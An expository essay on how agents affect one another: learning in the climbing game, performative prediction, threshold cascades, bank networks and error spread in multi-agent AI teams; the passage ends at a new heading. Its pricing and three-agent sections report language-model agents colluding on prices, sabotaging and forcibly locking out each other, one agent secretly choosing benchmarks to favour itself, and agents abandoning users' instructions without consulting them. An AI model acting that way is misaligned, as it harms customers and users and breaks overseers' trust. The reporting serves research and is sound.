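Garrido-Merchán's proposition about fixed rules applies to an agent that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma, with a discount factor of 0.9, against a partner who plays tit for tat. The partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's last move. Although the partner reacts, the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process with two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, defecting forever is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14, and alternating between the two is worth about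 26. A single-agent learning method can learn by trial and error that cooperation is best without representing the partner as an agent, provided that it keeps track of its own last move.

If the partner also learns, it may discover that it can get 5 a round instead of 3 by defecting once the agent has settled into cooperating every round. When the partner starts defecting, the agent gets 0 a round from cooperating. The agent's estimate of 30 was correct when it was made but no longer is.

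Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this problem for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. After each round with reward r, the agent moves the estimate a little towards the reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

In a fixed environment, the estimates converge to the true averages if the agent keeps trying every action and λ shrinks slowly enough. This guarantee fails when other agents are learning too, but Claus and Boutilier note that the method can still work if everyone's strategy eventually settles. They showed that strategies do settle in repeated games where all agents receive the same reward, as long as the agents gradually experiment less. Play then reaches an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one.

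### The climbing game

Their best-known example is the climbing game. Two agents choose an action at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Column agent plays X | Column agent plays Y | Column agent plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents want the 11. But they don't know the table, and they begin by trying actions more or less at random. Against a partner who picks each action a third of the time, the row agent's expected payoffs are

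- X: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3
- Y: (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 ≈ −7.7
- Z: (0 + 6 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.7

The best outcome requires X, but X looks terrible to the row agent, and Z looks best. The column agent also finds Z best, at about 1.7, so the pair soon settles on Z and Z for a payoff of 5. The column agent then finds that Y pays 6 while its partner plays Z, and switches. After that, the row agent finds that Y pays 7 against Y, and switches as well. They stay there, short of the best payoff of 11, because either agent would get less by switching alone. If the column agent only ever plays X or Y, X is the row agent's best choice only when the column agent plays X more than about 77% of the time.

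Suppose the row agent moves from Y to X. In the three-term decomposition, the direct effect is −37 and the spillover is also −37, since both agents' payoffs fall from 7 to −30. If the column agent then responds with X, both payoffs rise to 11, so the response effect is +82 and the total effect is +8. An agent using an isolated model would reject the move as a large loss. Selfishness doesn't explain the rejection, because the two agents always receive the same payoff.

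Newer methods also get stuck on inferior outcomes. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine algorithms on the climbing game in episodes of 25 rounds, where perfect play earns 275. Most averaged about 175, or 7 a round, and the best averaged 195. They also ran a game in which the best joint outcomes give 10, a safe one gives 2, and a failed attempt at the 10 can bring a penalty. All nine algorithms earned 10 a round when the penalty was zero and 2 a round when it was 25.

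Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which track only their own actions, with "joint action learners", which estimate the value of every combination of actions and count how often their partner takes each action. The joint action learners did little better, because knowing that both playing X yields a reward of 11 is of little use to an agent that expects its partner to play Y.

Many current methods use a centralised critic, a component that has access to all the agents' information during training and estimates how well they are doing. Each agent still acts only on what it can observe itself. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't remove the difficulty. When critics use the agents' histories, a centralised critic and separate critics for each agent change the agents' behaviour in the same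 direction on average, but the centralised critic adds more noise.

Optimism does help. An optimistic agent judges an action by how well it could turn out if the partner cooperated, so a few results of −30 don't stop it from choosing X. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of a standard algorithm reached the payoff of 11, while the ordinary version got stuck at a lower one. But Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic agents did badly in a game with two equally good outcomes, because each agent assumed that the other would match its choice. Agents that weighed their optimism by what the partner was likely to do reached one of the good outcomes every time.

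### Why independent learning often works anyway

Learners that ignore each other can also do well. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit learned separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent method that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. On several of the hardest maps, these teams beat methods that used central information. On one map they won 80% of test battles, while the published result for PPO with a centralised critic was zero.

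That gap probably had more to do with implementation than with independence, since Papoudakis and colleagues tuned both versions themselves and got nearly equal scores on the same map (18.0 and 17.1). Even equal scores are a good result for agents that treat their teammates as part of the environment. Lyu and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of critic on most of the benchmarks they tried. In the one small environment tested in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025), however, independent PPO scored much lower than PPO with a centralised critic (−23.2 against 1.9).

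Part of the explanation is that the benchmarks are undemanding. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 cooperative scenarios in which agents are supposed to need memory to work out what they can't see. Memory improved performance in only 16. The agents were not unconnected, though. In 30 scenarios, one agent's past helped to predict a teammate's next action, even after accounting for the teammate's own past. So independent learners can succeed where agents affect one another, if the task doesn't require them to reason about it. (These are findings about agents trained with common methods, and a better method might make more use of memory.)

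The climbing game is hard because trying the right action alone brings a large penalty, and because both agents must switch to it at the same moment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft battles avoid the need for a simultaneous switch because they unfold over time, which turns one difficult joint decision into a series of easier ones. Their independent learners still failed in a simpler game that penalized uncoordinated attempts, so the learning method itself had not solved the coordination problem.

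Whether an agent can do reasonably well on its own also matters. In a foraging task used by Papoudakis and colleagues, walking to nearby food and trying to pick it up is a decent policy whatever the others do. Independent learners had more trouble when an item was too heavy for one agent. In a warehouse task, robots could see only the nine squares around them. With four robots, which could block each other in the narrow aisles, PPO scored 49 with a centralised critic and 32 without. With two robots, which rarely met, the scores were 21 and 20.

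The last important factor is how quickly the other agents change compared with how quickly an agent can learn about them. Some methods learn from stored experience, and in a group much of that experience comes from a time when the partners behaved differently. PPO learns from fresh experience and limits how much each update changes the agent's policy. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed these limits, performance collapsed on all six maps they tested, and slowing down the learning didn't restore it. They suspect the limits prevent sudden changes that would disrupt the other agents' learning.

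In all of these tasks, the agents share a reward. When agents' interests conflict, one agent may learn to do better at the others' expense, which gives the others a reason to keep changing their behavior.

### When using a model changes the data

This problem also arises when the other agents are people rather than learning algorithms. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised it for government policy. Economists used equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people had made their past choices with past policies in mind, and would choose differently under new ones.

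Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products and hire more workers. While everyone expects 2% inflation, the data show a reliable trade-off, and an economist would predict that a policy of 6% inflation will lower unemployment to 4%. It does at first, but once people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%. The economist's equation fit the past data but left out expectations, which the policy changed.

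The Lucas critique doesn't imply that every estimated relationship will break down or provide a general estimate of how large the shift will be. Lucas wanted economists to model things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive people's responses from those. This approach works only as well as its account of how people form expectations.

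In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a precise form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then the data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on which model is in use. Companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining on the latest batch. Each retrained model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that its predecessor produced:

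θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means that the data determine the best model more precisely. The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. The proof shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so errors shrink towards zero if this factor is below 1.

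Consider a shop that forecasts weekly sales of a product and puts the forecast quantity on display. A bigger display attracts more buyers, so the forecast affects sales. The model is a single number θ and the loss is ½(sales − θ)². Its slope is θ − sales, so β and γ both equal 1, and the threshold for ε is 1. The table follows two such shops, each of which starts with a forecast of 22 and then uses last week's sales as the new forecast:

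| Retraining round | Sales = 10 + 0.5 × forecast (ε = 0.5) | Sales = 1.5 × forecast − 10 (ε = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 21 | 23 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 20.25 | 26.75 |
| 4 | 20.13 | 30.13 |

A forecast of 20 would come true in both shops. In the first, where the sensitivity is 0.5, retraining halves the error each week and the forecast approaches 20. In the second, where it is 1.5, the error grows by half each week until something outside the model, such as shelf space, stops it. The second shop's manager would see sales beat the forecast every week and might well conclude that demand was booming.

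Above the threshold, retraining can fail but doesn't always, since ε, β and γ describe the worst case. Still, the condition can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues constructed failures for every sensitivity at or above the threshold. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) established the same threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts a model in steps instead of refitting it.

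Even a stable model may not have the smallest error. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model's forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome are partly self-fulfilling. When the natural difference between two groups and the strength of the feedback are both 0.2, the stable model gives one group a 75% chance, which is correct. But the model with the lowest average error predicts 83% when the true rate is 77%. The exaggerated forecast pushes people towards the predicted outcome, which makes them easier to predict. A lender that judged its model only by accuracy would have the same incentive to exaggerate risks.

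Retraining is less likely to settle on a stable prediction when a small change in a prediction triggers a large response. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts one half or less, and 0 if it predicts more. No single prediction is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

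Their solution is to use a mixture of models. Any learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight, produces a sequence of models that is stable if the learner picks among them at random. This holds however strongly people respond. In the example, a learner that retrains on all the outcomes so far, not just the last one, goes from 0 to 1 and then to 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half. The theorem is reassuring about runaway retraining, but stability concerns only the learner's own loss, not the effects on the people whose behaviour the model has changed.

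### Pricing algorithms

Sellers react to each other's prices, and software now lets them do so within minutes. Suppose two shops buy a product for 10, sell it for 14, and share 100 customers a week. Each earns 50 × 4 = 200 a week. If one cuts its price to 13 and takes all the customers, it earns 300. If the other matches the cut a week later, each then earns 150. The isolated calculation gives a gain of 100 a week, but the shop earns 100 more for one week and 50 less every week after that. A seller that expects a quick match therefore has good reason to keep its price at 14, and customers pay more as a result.

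Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. With two sellers, profits typically ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, which is what keeps a human cartel together. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more in a stable simulated market, so it was unclear whether real sellers' algorithms would ever learn to do the same.

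Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. The software's effect on one station thus depended on what its rival was using, so a trial at a single station would have missed the rise in margins. The pattern fits algorithms that have learned to avoid undercutting each other, although price data alone can't show what the software was doing.

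Agents based on language models don't have to learn about pricing from scratch. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price of 10, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

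Anthropic calls the second result collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence for it. Sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when fierce competition pushes the price down to cost. The agents may also have matched partly because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. It would help to know how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report, and what happened if one agent undercut the rest. The version with a private channel is much clearer evidence of collusion, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Removing the channel makes such agreements harder to detect but leaves the incentive to match prices in place.

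### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also respond badly when they misunderstand why others are in their way. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared computer and told each to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, no agent knew the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model it tested.

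Any one of these agents could have worked on the task alone without conflict, but together they kept undoing one another's changes. All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. The agents affected by each countermeasure then saw it as further proof of hostility.

The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In these runs, the agents typically realised that the others were following conflicting instructions, explained themselves in written messages, cleaned up the damage and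 asked a human to decide.

The 98% measures only how the runs ended, and in some of them a Mythos agent shut the others out by force before reversing this and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make agents more cooperative, since a more capable agent can also take forceful action faster.

A truce doesn't necessarily serve the users either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three versions and let the winner keep the program. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without consulting those users.

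Each model in this experiment negotiated only with copies of itself, so both sides were equally inclined to settle. A model that backs down against its own copies might lose to a different model that doesn't back down.

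## How a local change spreads through a network

In the examples so far, the agents that responded dealt directly with the agent that moved first. In a larger network, one agent's switch can lead a neighbour to switch, which then affects agents that have never dealt with the first one. Whether this chain, called a cascade, stops after one step or reaches everyone can depend on details that no study of a single agent would reveal.

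### A crowd of one hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they stand to gain and in how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the riot grows. In this crowd, one person has a threshold of 0, one has 1, one has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. The person with threshold 2 then joins those two, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

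Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds. The typical person's disposition therefore doesn't determine the outcome, and the size of a riot is poor evidence of what the typical person wanted.

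Less artificial crowds can be just as sensitive. Let r(t) be the share of people rioting in round t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, the riot stops at about six people. If it is slightly above, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is 25 in both cases.

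Chance also affects how far a riot spreads. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no one riots. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so there is one rioter. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting. Friendships can also change the outcome. When Granovetter simulated people giving more weight to friends than to strangers, the original crowd of 100 most often ended with a single rioter.

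These people are implausibly strict, however. Someone with a threshold of 2 will never join a riot of one, however long it lasts. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict rule with a probability of taking part:

p = 1/(1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group that took part in the previous round. Someone whose threshold is 10 points above L has about a 12% chance of joining, and someone whose threshold is 30 points above L has about a 0.2% chance. People who have joined can also drop out.

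The random element made outcomes easier to predict in groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. With strict thresholds, about a quarter of these groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the random element, all of them reached nearly full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and bridged the gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 rounds. Groups of 10 remained almost as unpredictable as before, since they had larger gaps and fewer people who might bridge them.

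When people were less keen to take part, randomness sometimes started a cascade in a group with too few instigators. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation, and it made the outcome less predictable.

These results come from simulations in which each person's lapses are independent of everyone else's. They suggest that one person's threshold will rarely decide what a large crowd does, but the outcome still depends on how people react to one another. At the critical point, only about 2% of people would riot alone, yet everyone ends up rioting.

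### How many switches each switch triggers

Let R be the average number of further switches that each switch triggers directly. This is the branching ratio (epidemiologists call the equivalent for a disease its reproduction number). One initial switch leads on average to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first switch, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

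The expected total is 2 switches when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. An isolated model counts only the first switch, so it misses half of the total in the first case and nine tenths in the second. Small changes in R matter much more when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected total from 2 to 2.5, but raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of switches that each switch triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, with mean R = 0.9. Then about 41% of initial switches trigger no others, and the average of 10 comes largely from a few long cascades.

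With R = 1.1, each generation is on average 10% larger than the last, so the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies, although a real network eventually runs out of agents. About 82% of disturbances still die out by chance, after 11 switches on average. The other 18% grow large and, if a single contact is enough to pass the change on, reach about 18% of a large random network. Most disturbances therefore look much the same at R = 1.1 as at R = 0.9, and a long record of small cascades doesn't rule out a large one.

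The branching ratio also explains why Granovetter's first crowd is so fragile. Each new rioter triggers exactly one more, so R is 1 and a single gap ends the chain. In the bell-curve version, the slope of F plays the role of R. At the critical standard deviation, this slope reaches 1 at the point where the riot would otherwise have stopped.

### Watts's condition for global cascades

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see everyone else. Watts (2002), in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks*, studied agents who see only their neighbours in an interaction graph. An agent switches when the fraction of its neighbours that have switched reaches its threshold, and it never switches back. Watts asked when a single switch can set off a global cascade, one that reaches a substantial share of even a very large network.

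*The structure and function of complex networks* explains that a large random network has very few short loops, so early in a cascade an agent will almost never have two neighbours that have already switched. For the cascade to spread at this stage, an agent with k neighbours must switch when just one of them, a fraction 1/k, has switched. Watts calls such agents vulnerable. With a threshold of one fifth, an agent is vulnerable if it has five or fewer neighbours.

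To find R, follow a link from an agent that has just switched. Agents with many links are at the end of more links, so the chance of arriving at an agent with k links is k·pₖ/z, where pₖ is the share of agents with k links and z is the average number of links. That agent switches if it is vulnerable, which has probability vₖ, and it then has k − 1 other links along which the cascade can continue. Adding up over all values of k gives

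R = Σ k(k − 1) · pₖ · vₖ / z

and Watts's condition for global cascades is R > 1. In other words, the vulnerable agents must form a connected cluster that takes in a sizeable share of the network.

The table applies this to networks with randomly placed links, where every agent has a threshold of one fifth. For comparison, the last column gives R for a disease that spreads along each link with probability one quarter.

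| Average number of links | R, threshold of one fifth | R, disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 2.00 |

Global cascades are possible here only between about 1 and 5.8 links per agent. Below that range, nearly every agent is vulnerable, but the network consists of small separate pieces, so a cascade soon runs out of neighbours. Above it, a cascade can't spread widely despite the many links, because one switched neighbour is too small a share to persuade an agent who has, say, eight neighbours (12.5%). As *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) points out, a network can be connected as a whole and still lack a large connected cluster of vulnerable agents.

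More links always make a disease spread more. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares diseases with threshold cascades in networks where agents have similar numbers of links. A disease spreads widely if its transmission rate is above one divided by the average number of links, whereas a threshold cascade can spread widely if its threshold is below that value.

Watts's condition describes how a cascade starts, but not how far it goes. Once the vulnerable agents have switched, the remaining agents may see several switched neighbours and switch too. Cascades near the upper limit are therefore rare but very large, and they can occur even beyond it. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations of networks with 10,000 agents in which one switch occasionally flipped the entire network, at densities where the condition rules this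 out. The cascades spread from one cluster of vulnerable agents to another, which the theory doesn't account for because it assumes an infinite network without loops. An R slightly below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee safety in a real network, and a modest number of trial disturbances could easily miss the rare one that reaches everybody.

### When one exposure is not enough

Sociologists distinguish simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough to spread a change, from complex contagion, in which an agent needs to see several others switch first. Diseases and news usually spread by simple contagion. Participation in a strike or the use of an expensive technology often spreads by complex contagion, because people want to know that others have taken the same risk.

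Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. A practice spreads to anyone who knows at least two people who follow it. If two adjacent people start, the person on either side of the pair knows both of them and takes it up. The next person along then knows two followers and does the same, and the practice spreads around the whole ring.

If one of the first two people also had a link to a stranger on the far side of the network, a disease could start a second outbreak there, but the practice couldn't spread to the stranger, who would know only one follower. If the links were instead completely random, with each person still having four contacts, the chance that the first two people had an acquaintance in common would be less than 2%, and the practice would almost certainly stop with them. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola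 and Macy, 2007) makes this argument. The long links that help a disease most do little to spread a complex contagion unless several of them lead to the same place.

Clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, hinders the spread of a disease because many contacts lead to people who are already infected, but it helps a complex contagion by providing the repeated exposure it needs. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) cites work in which global threshold cascades occurred more easily on clustered networks than on unclustered ones with the same numbers of links. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports that clustering enlarges cascades at intermediate densities but shrinks them when links are very scarce or very plentiful. One reason may be that many agents in Watts's model are vulnerable, meaning that one active neighbour is enough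 to change them, so clustering only hinders the spread among them.

A measure that slows a disease can therefore speed up a complex contagion. If a company divides its staff into close-knit teams with few contacts between them, a computer virus may spread more slowly, but a risky working habit that needs social support may take hold more easily within each team.

### Banks that owe each other money

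Financial networks raise the same question about density, because links between banks can both share losses and pass them on. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that owe money to one another and to outside creditors, where the outside creditors must be paid first. If one bank's investments go wrong and it can't repay the other banks in full, they lose money too and may fail in turn.

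A simplified version shows the mechanism. Ten banks each have a buffer of 10. A bank fails if its losses exceed the buffer, and it passes the excess to the banks that lent to it. In the first network, each bank has borrowed equally from all nine others. In the second, the banks form a ring and each has borrowed from only one other. The third network consists of two separate groups of five, in which each bank has borrowed equally from the other four. The table shows how many banks fail when one of them suffers a loss of 55 or 145:

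| Network | Loss of 55 | Loss of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten linked | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 5 | 10 |
| Two separate groups | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of 55, the first bank uses up its buffer of 10 and passes on 45. If all ten banks are linked, each of the other nine loses 5 and survives. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole 45, absorbs 10 and passes on 35, and so on until the sixth bank absorbs the rest. With a loss of 145, sharing no longer helps, because each of the other nine banks would lose 15, which is more than its buffer. Separate groups do worse than the fully linked network with the smaller loss, but with the larger one they save five banks.

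The reversal comes when the loss exceeds the banks' combined buffers, which total 100 here. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi prove a general version for banks with large debts to one another. When the loss is below a critical size, the fully linked network is the most stable and the ring the least. Above that size, both are as fragile as a network can be, and groups with only weak links between them are safer. However, outside creditors bear more of the loss when the banks form separate groups. In the example, they lose 95, compared with 45 if all ten banks are linked.

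Whether more connections make a system safer or more dangerous depends on how large the shock is compared with the buffers. A system that has absorbed many small losses through its dense links may look very safe, but the same links would spread a large enough loss. In the model, the links are fixed and trouble starts at a single bank, so it leaves out banks that withdraw their loans in a panic.

### What passes between AI agents

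*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with AI agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Many of the researchers deliberately tried to make the agents misbehave. The cases include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. In one of the failed attempts, agents coordinated with each other over suspicious requests, so contact between agents may also spread caution.

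These cases show that a change can spread between agents outside a simulation. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not count the times an agent could have passed something on but didn't. Humans also prompted most of the agents' actions.

Controlled experiments give rates of spread, but these vary enormously. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, and in five of them the error reached every agent, even in some teams that had a reviewer. The error moved one step at a time when agents worked in a chain, but when a central agent directed the others, it spread to all of them as soon as the central agent had accepted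 it.

In these centralised teams, an error that began with the central agent reached everyone, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Averaging over all the agents where an error could start would hide this difference.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a spreading model to their data. In it, an error grows at first if

β · ρ(A) > δ

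where β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from a neighbour in one round, δ is the chance that it drops the error again, and ρ(A) is a measure of how densely the agents are linked (the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links). The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 2.5% per round, so agents hardly ever recovered by themselves. This may owe something to the planted error, since agents are supposed to trust their instructions and the others may have had no way to check a notice about a data source.

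A local change spreads less when agents have independent evidence. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) connected six copies of Grok 4.3 and made one report a false answer. Each of the others had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, while the false report had a stated reliability of 80%. The false answer passed directly to an average of 0.67 other agents when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five.

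The last two figures are above 1, which would mean runaway growth in a large network. But even with five links, only a third of the other agents ended up with the false answer. The agents followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so only those with a source less than 80% reliable ever adopted it. Once these agents, which Watts would call vulnerable, had switched, the false answer could spread no further. Because the agents followed the numbers so exactly, the experiment measures how links multiply exposure but gives little evidence of how gullible agents are in ordinary work.

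Niu and colleagues also examined the benefits of links. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, and takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. The majority will be right 90% of the time if the agent has 16 neighbours. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, R rises in proportion to the number of links. With moderately susceptible agents in their example, R stays below 1 up to 24 links, so 16 to 24 links give both accuracy and control of errors. With agents twice as susceptible, no network gives both. But if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, adding links weakens each one, and R doesn't depend on density. To judge whether another link is risky, a designer therefore has to know whether it adds communication or only redistributes it.

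Errors can also shrink as agents pass them along. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models that wrote and then revised answers on subjects such as photosynthesis and black holes. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. When individual claims passed from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened an error and 7.3% made one worse. But factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because agents also deleted or "corrected" true statements.

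Each model seems to have always held the same position in the chain. The average score for GPT-5.3 equals the average for the first position to six decimal places, and the score for LLaMA-3 equals that for the third position. Some of the improvement may therefore come from LLaMA-3 making fewer unsupported claims in general, rather than from agents correcting one another.

Even errors that spread readily can be stopped. Xie and colleagues added a layer of software that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with what the team has already confirmed. It sends back claims that contradict the record and can check uncertain ones against outside evidence before passing them on. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs without changing who could talk to whom. In their model, checking lowers β and raises δ, which can bring a team below the point where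 errors grow.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much a planted error hurts a team's final answer. They tested six team structures with three Qwen models, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. An error given to one agent lowered the team's accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. This is much milder than the total spread that Xie and colleagues found in most of the frameworks they tested, but they measured how far errors spread, and a team can spread an error among its agents and still answer correctly.

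Yu and colleagues also predicted much of the pattern from local measurements. They estimated how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these estimates along the links between agents. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that related the planted error to the final output and ignored the steps between. Studying agents one at a time was therefore useful, as long as the analyst also knew how they were connected.

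The damage was much greater when every agent started with the same error, which therefore didn't need to spread. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average.

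## Shared models and shared signals

Agents that start with the same error can fail together without contagion. The error can come from running on the same model, learning from the same data or reading the same report, so their failures can coincide even when the interaction graph shows no links between them.

### What correlation does to an average

People often deal with unreliable agents by consulting several and hoping that the errors cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors, r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Suppose that n agents each have an error with variance s², and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum is n · s² (one term for each agent) plus n(n − 1) · r · s² (one term for each ordered pair of agents). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

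s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For 100 agents with unrelated errors, this is 0.01s². If r is only 0.1, it is (1 + 9.9)/100 = 0.109s², which is nearly eleven times as large. The table shows how many independent agents would give an equally reliable average, a number equal to n/(1 + (n − 1)r):

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
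| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance approaches r · s², rather than zero, as the number of agents grows. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million agents reduce the variance no more than ten independent ones would.

In the earlier example of 100 agents that each fail with probability 0.1, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 3 to 9.9.

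### How often language models err together

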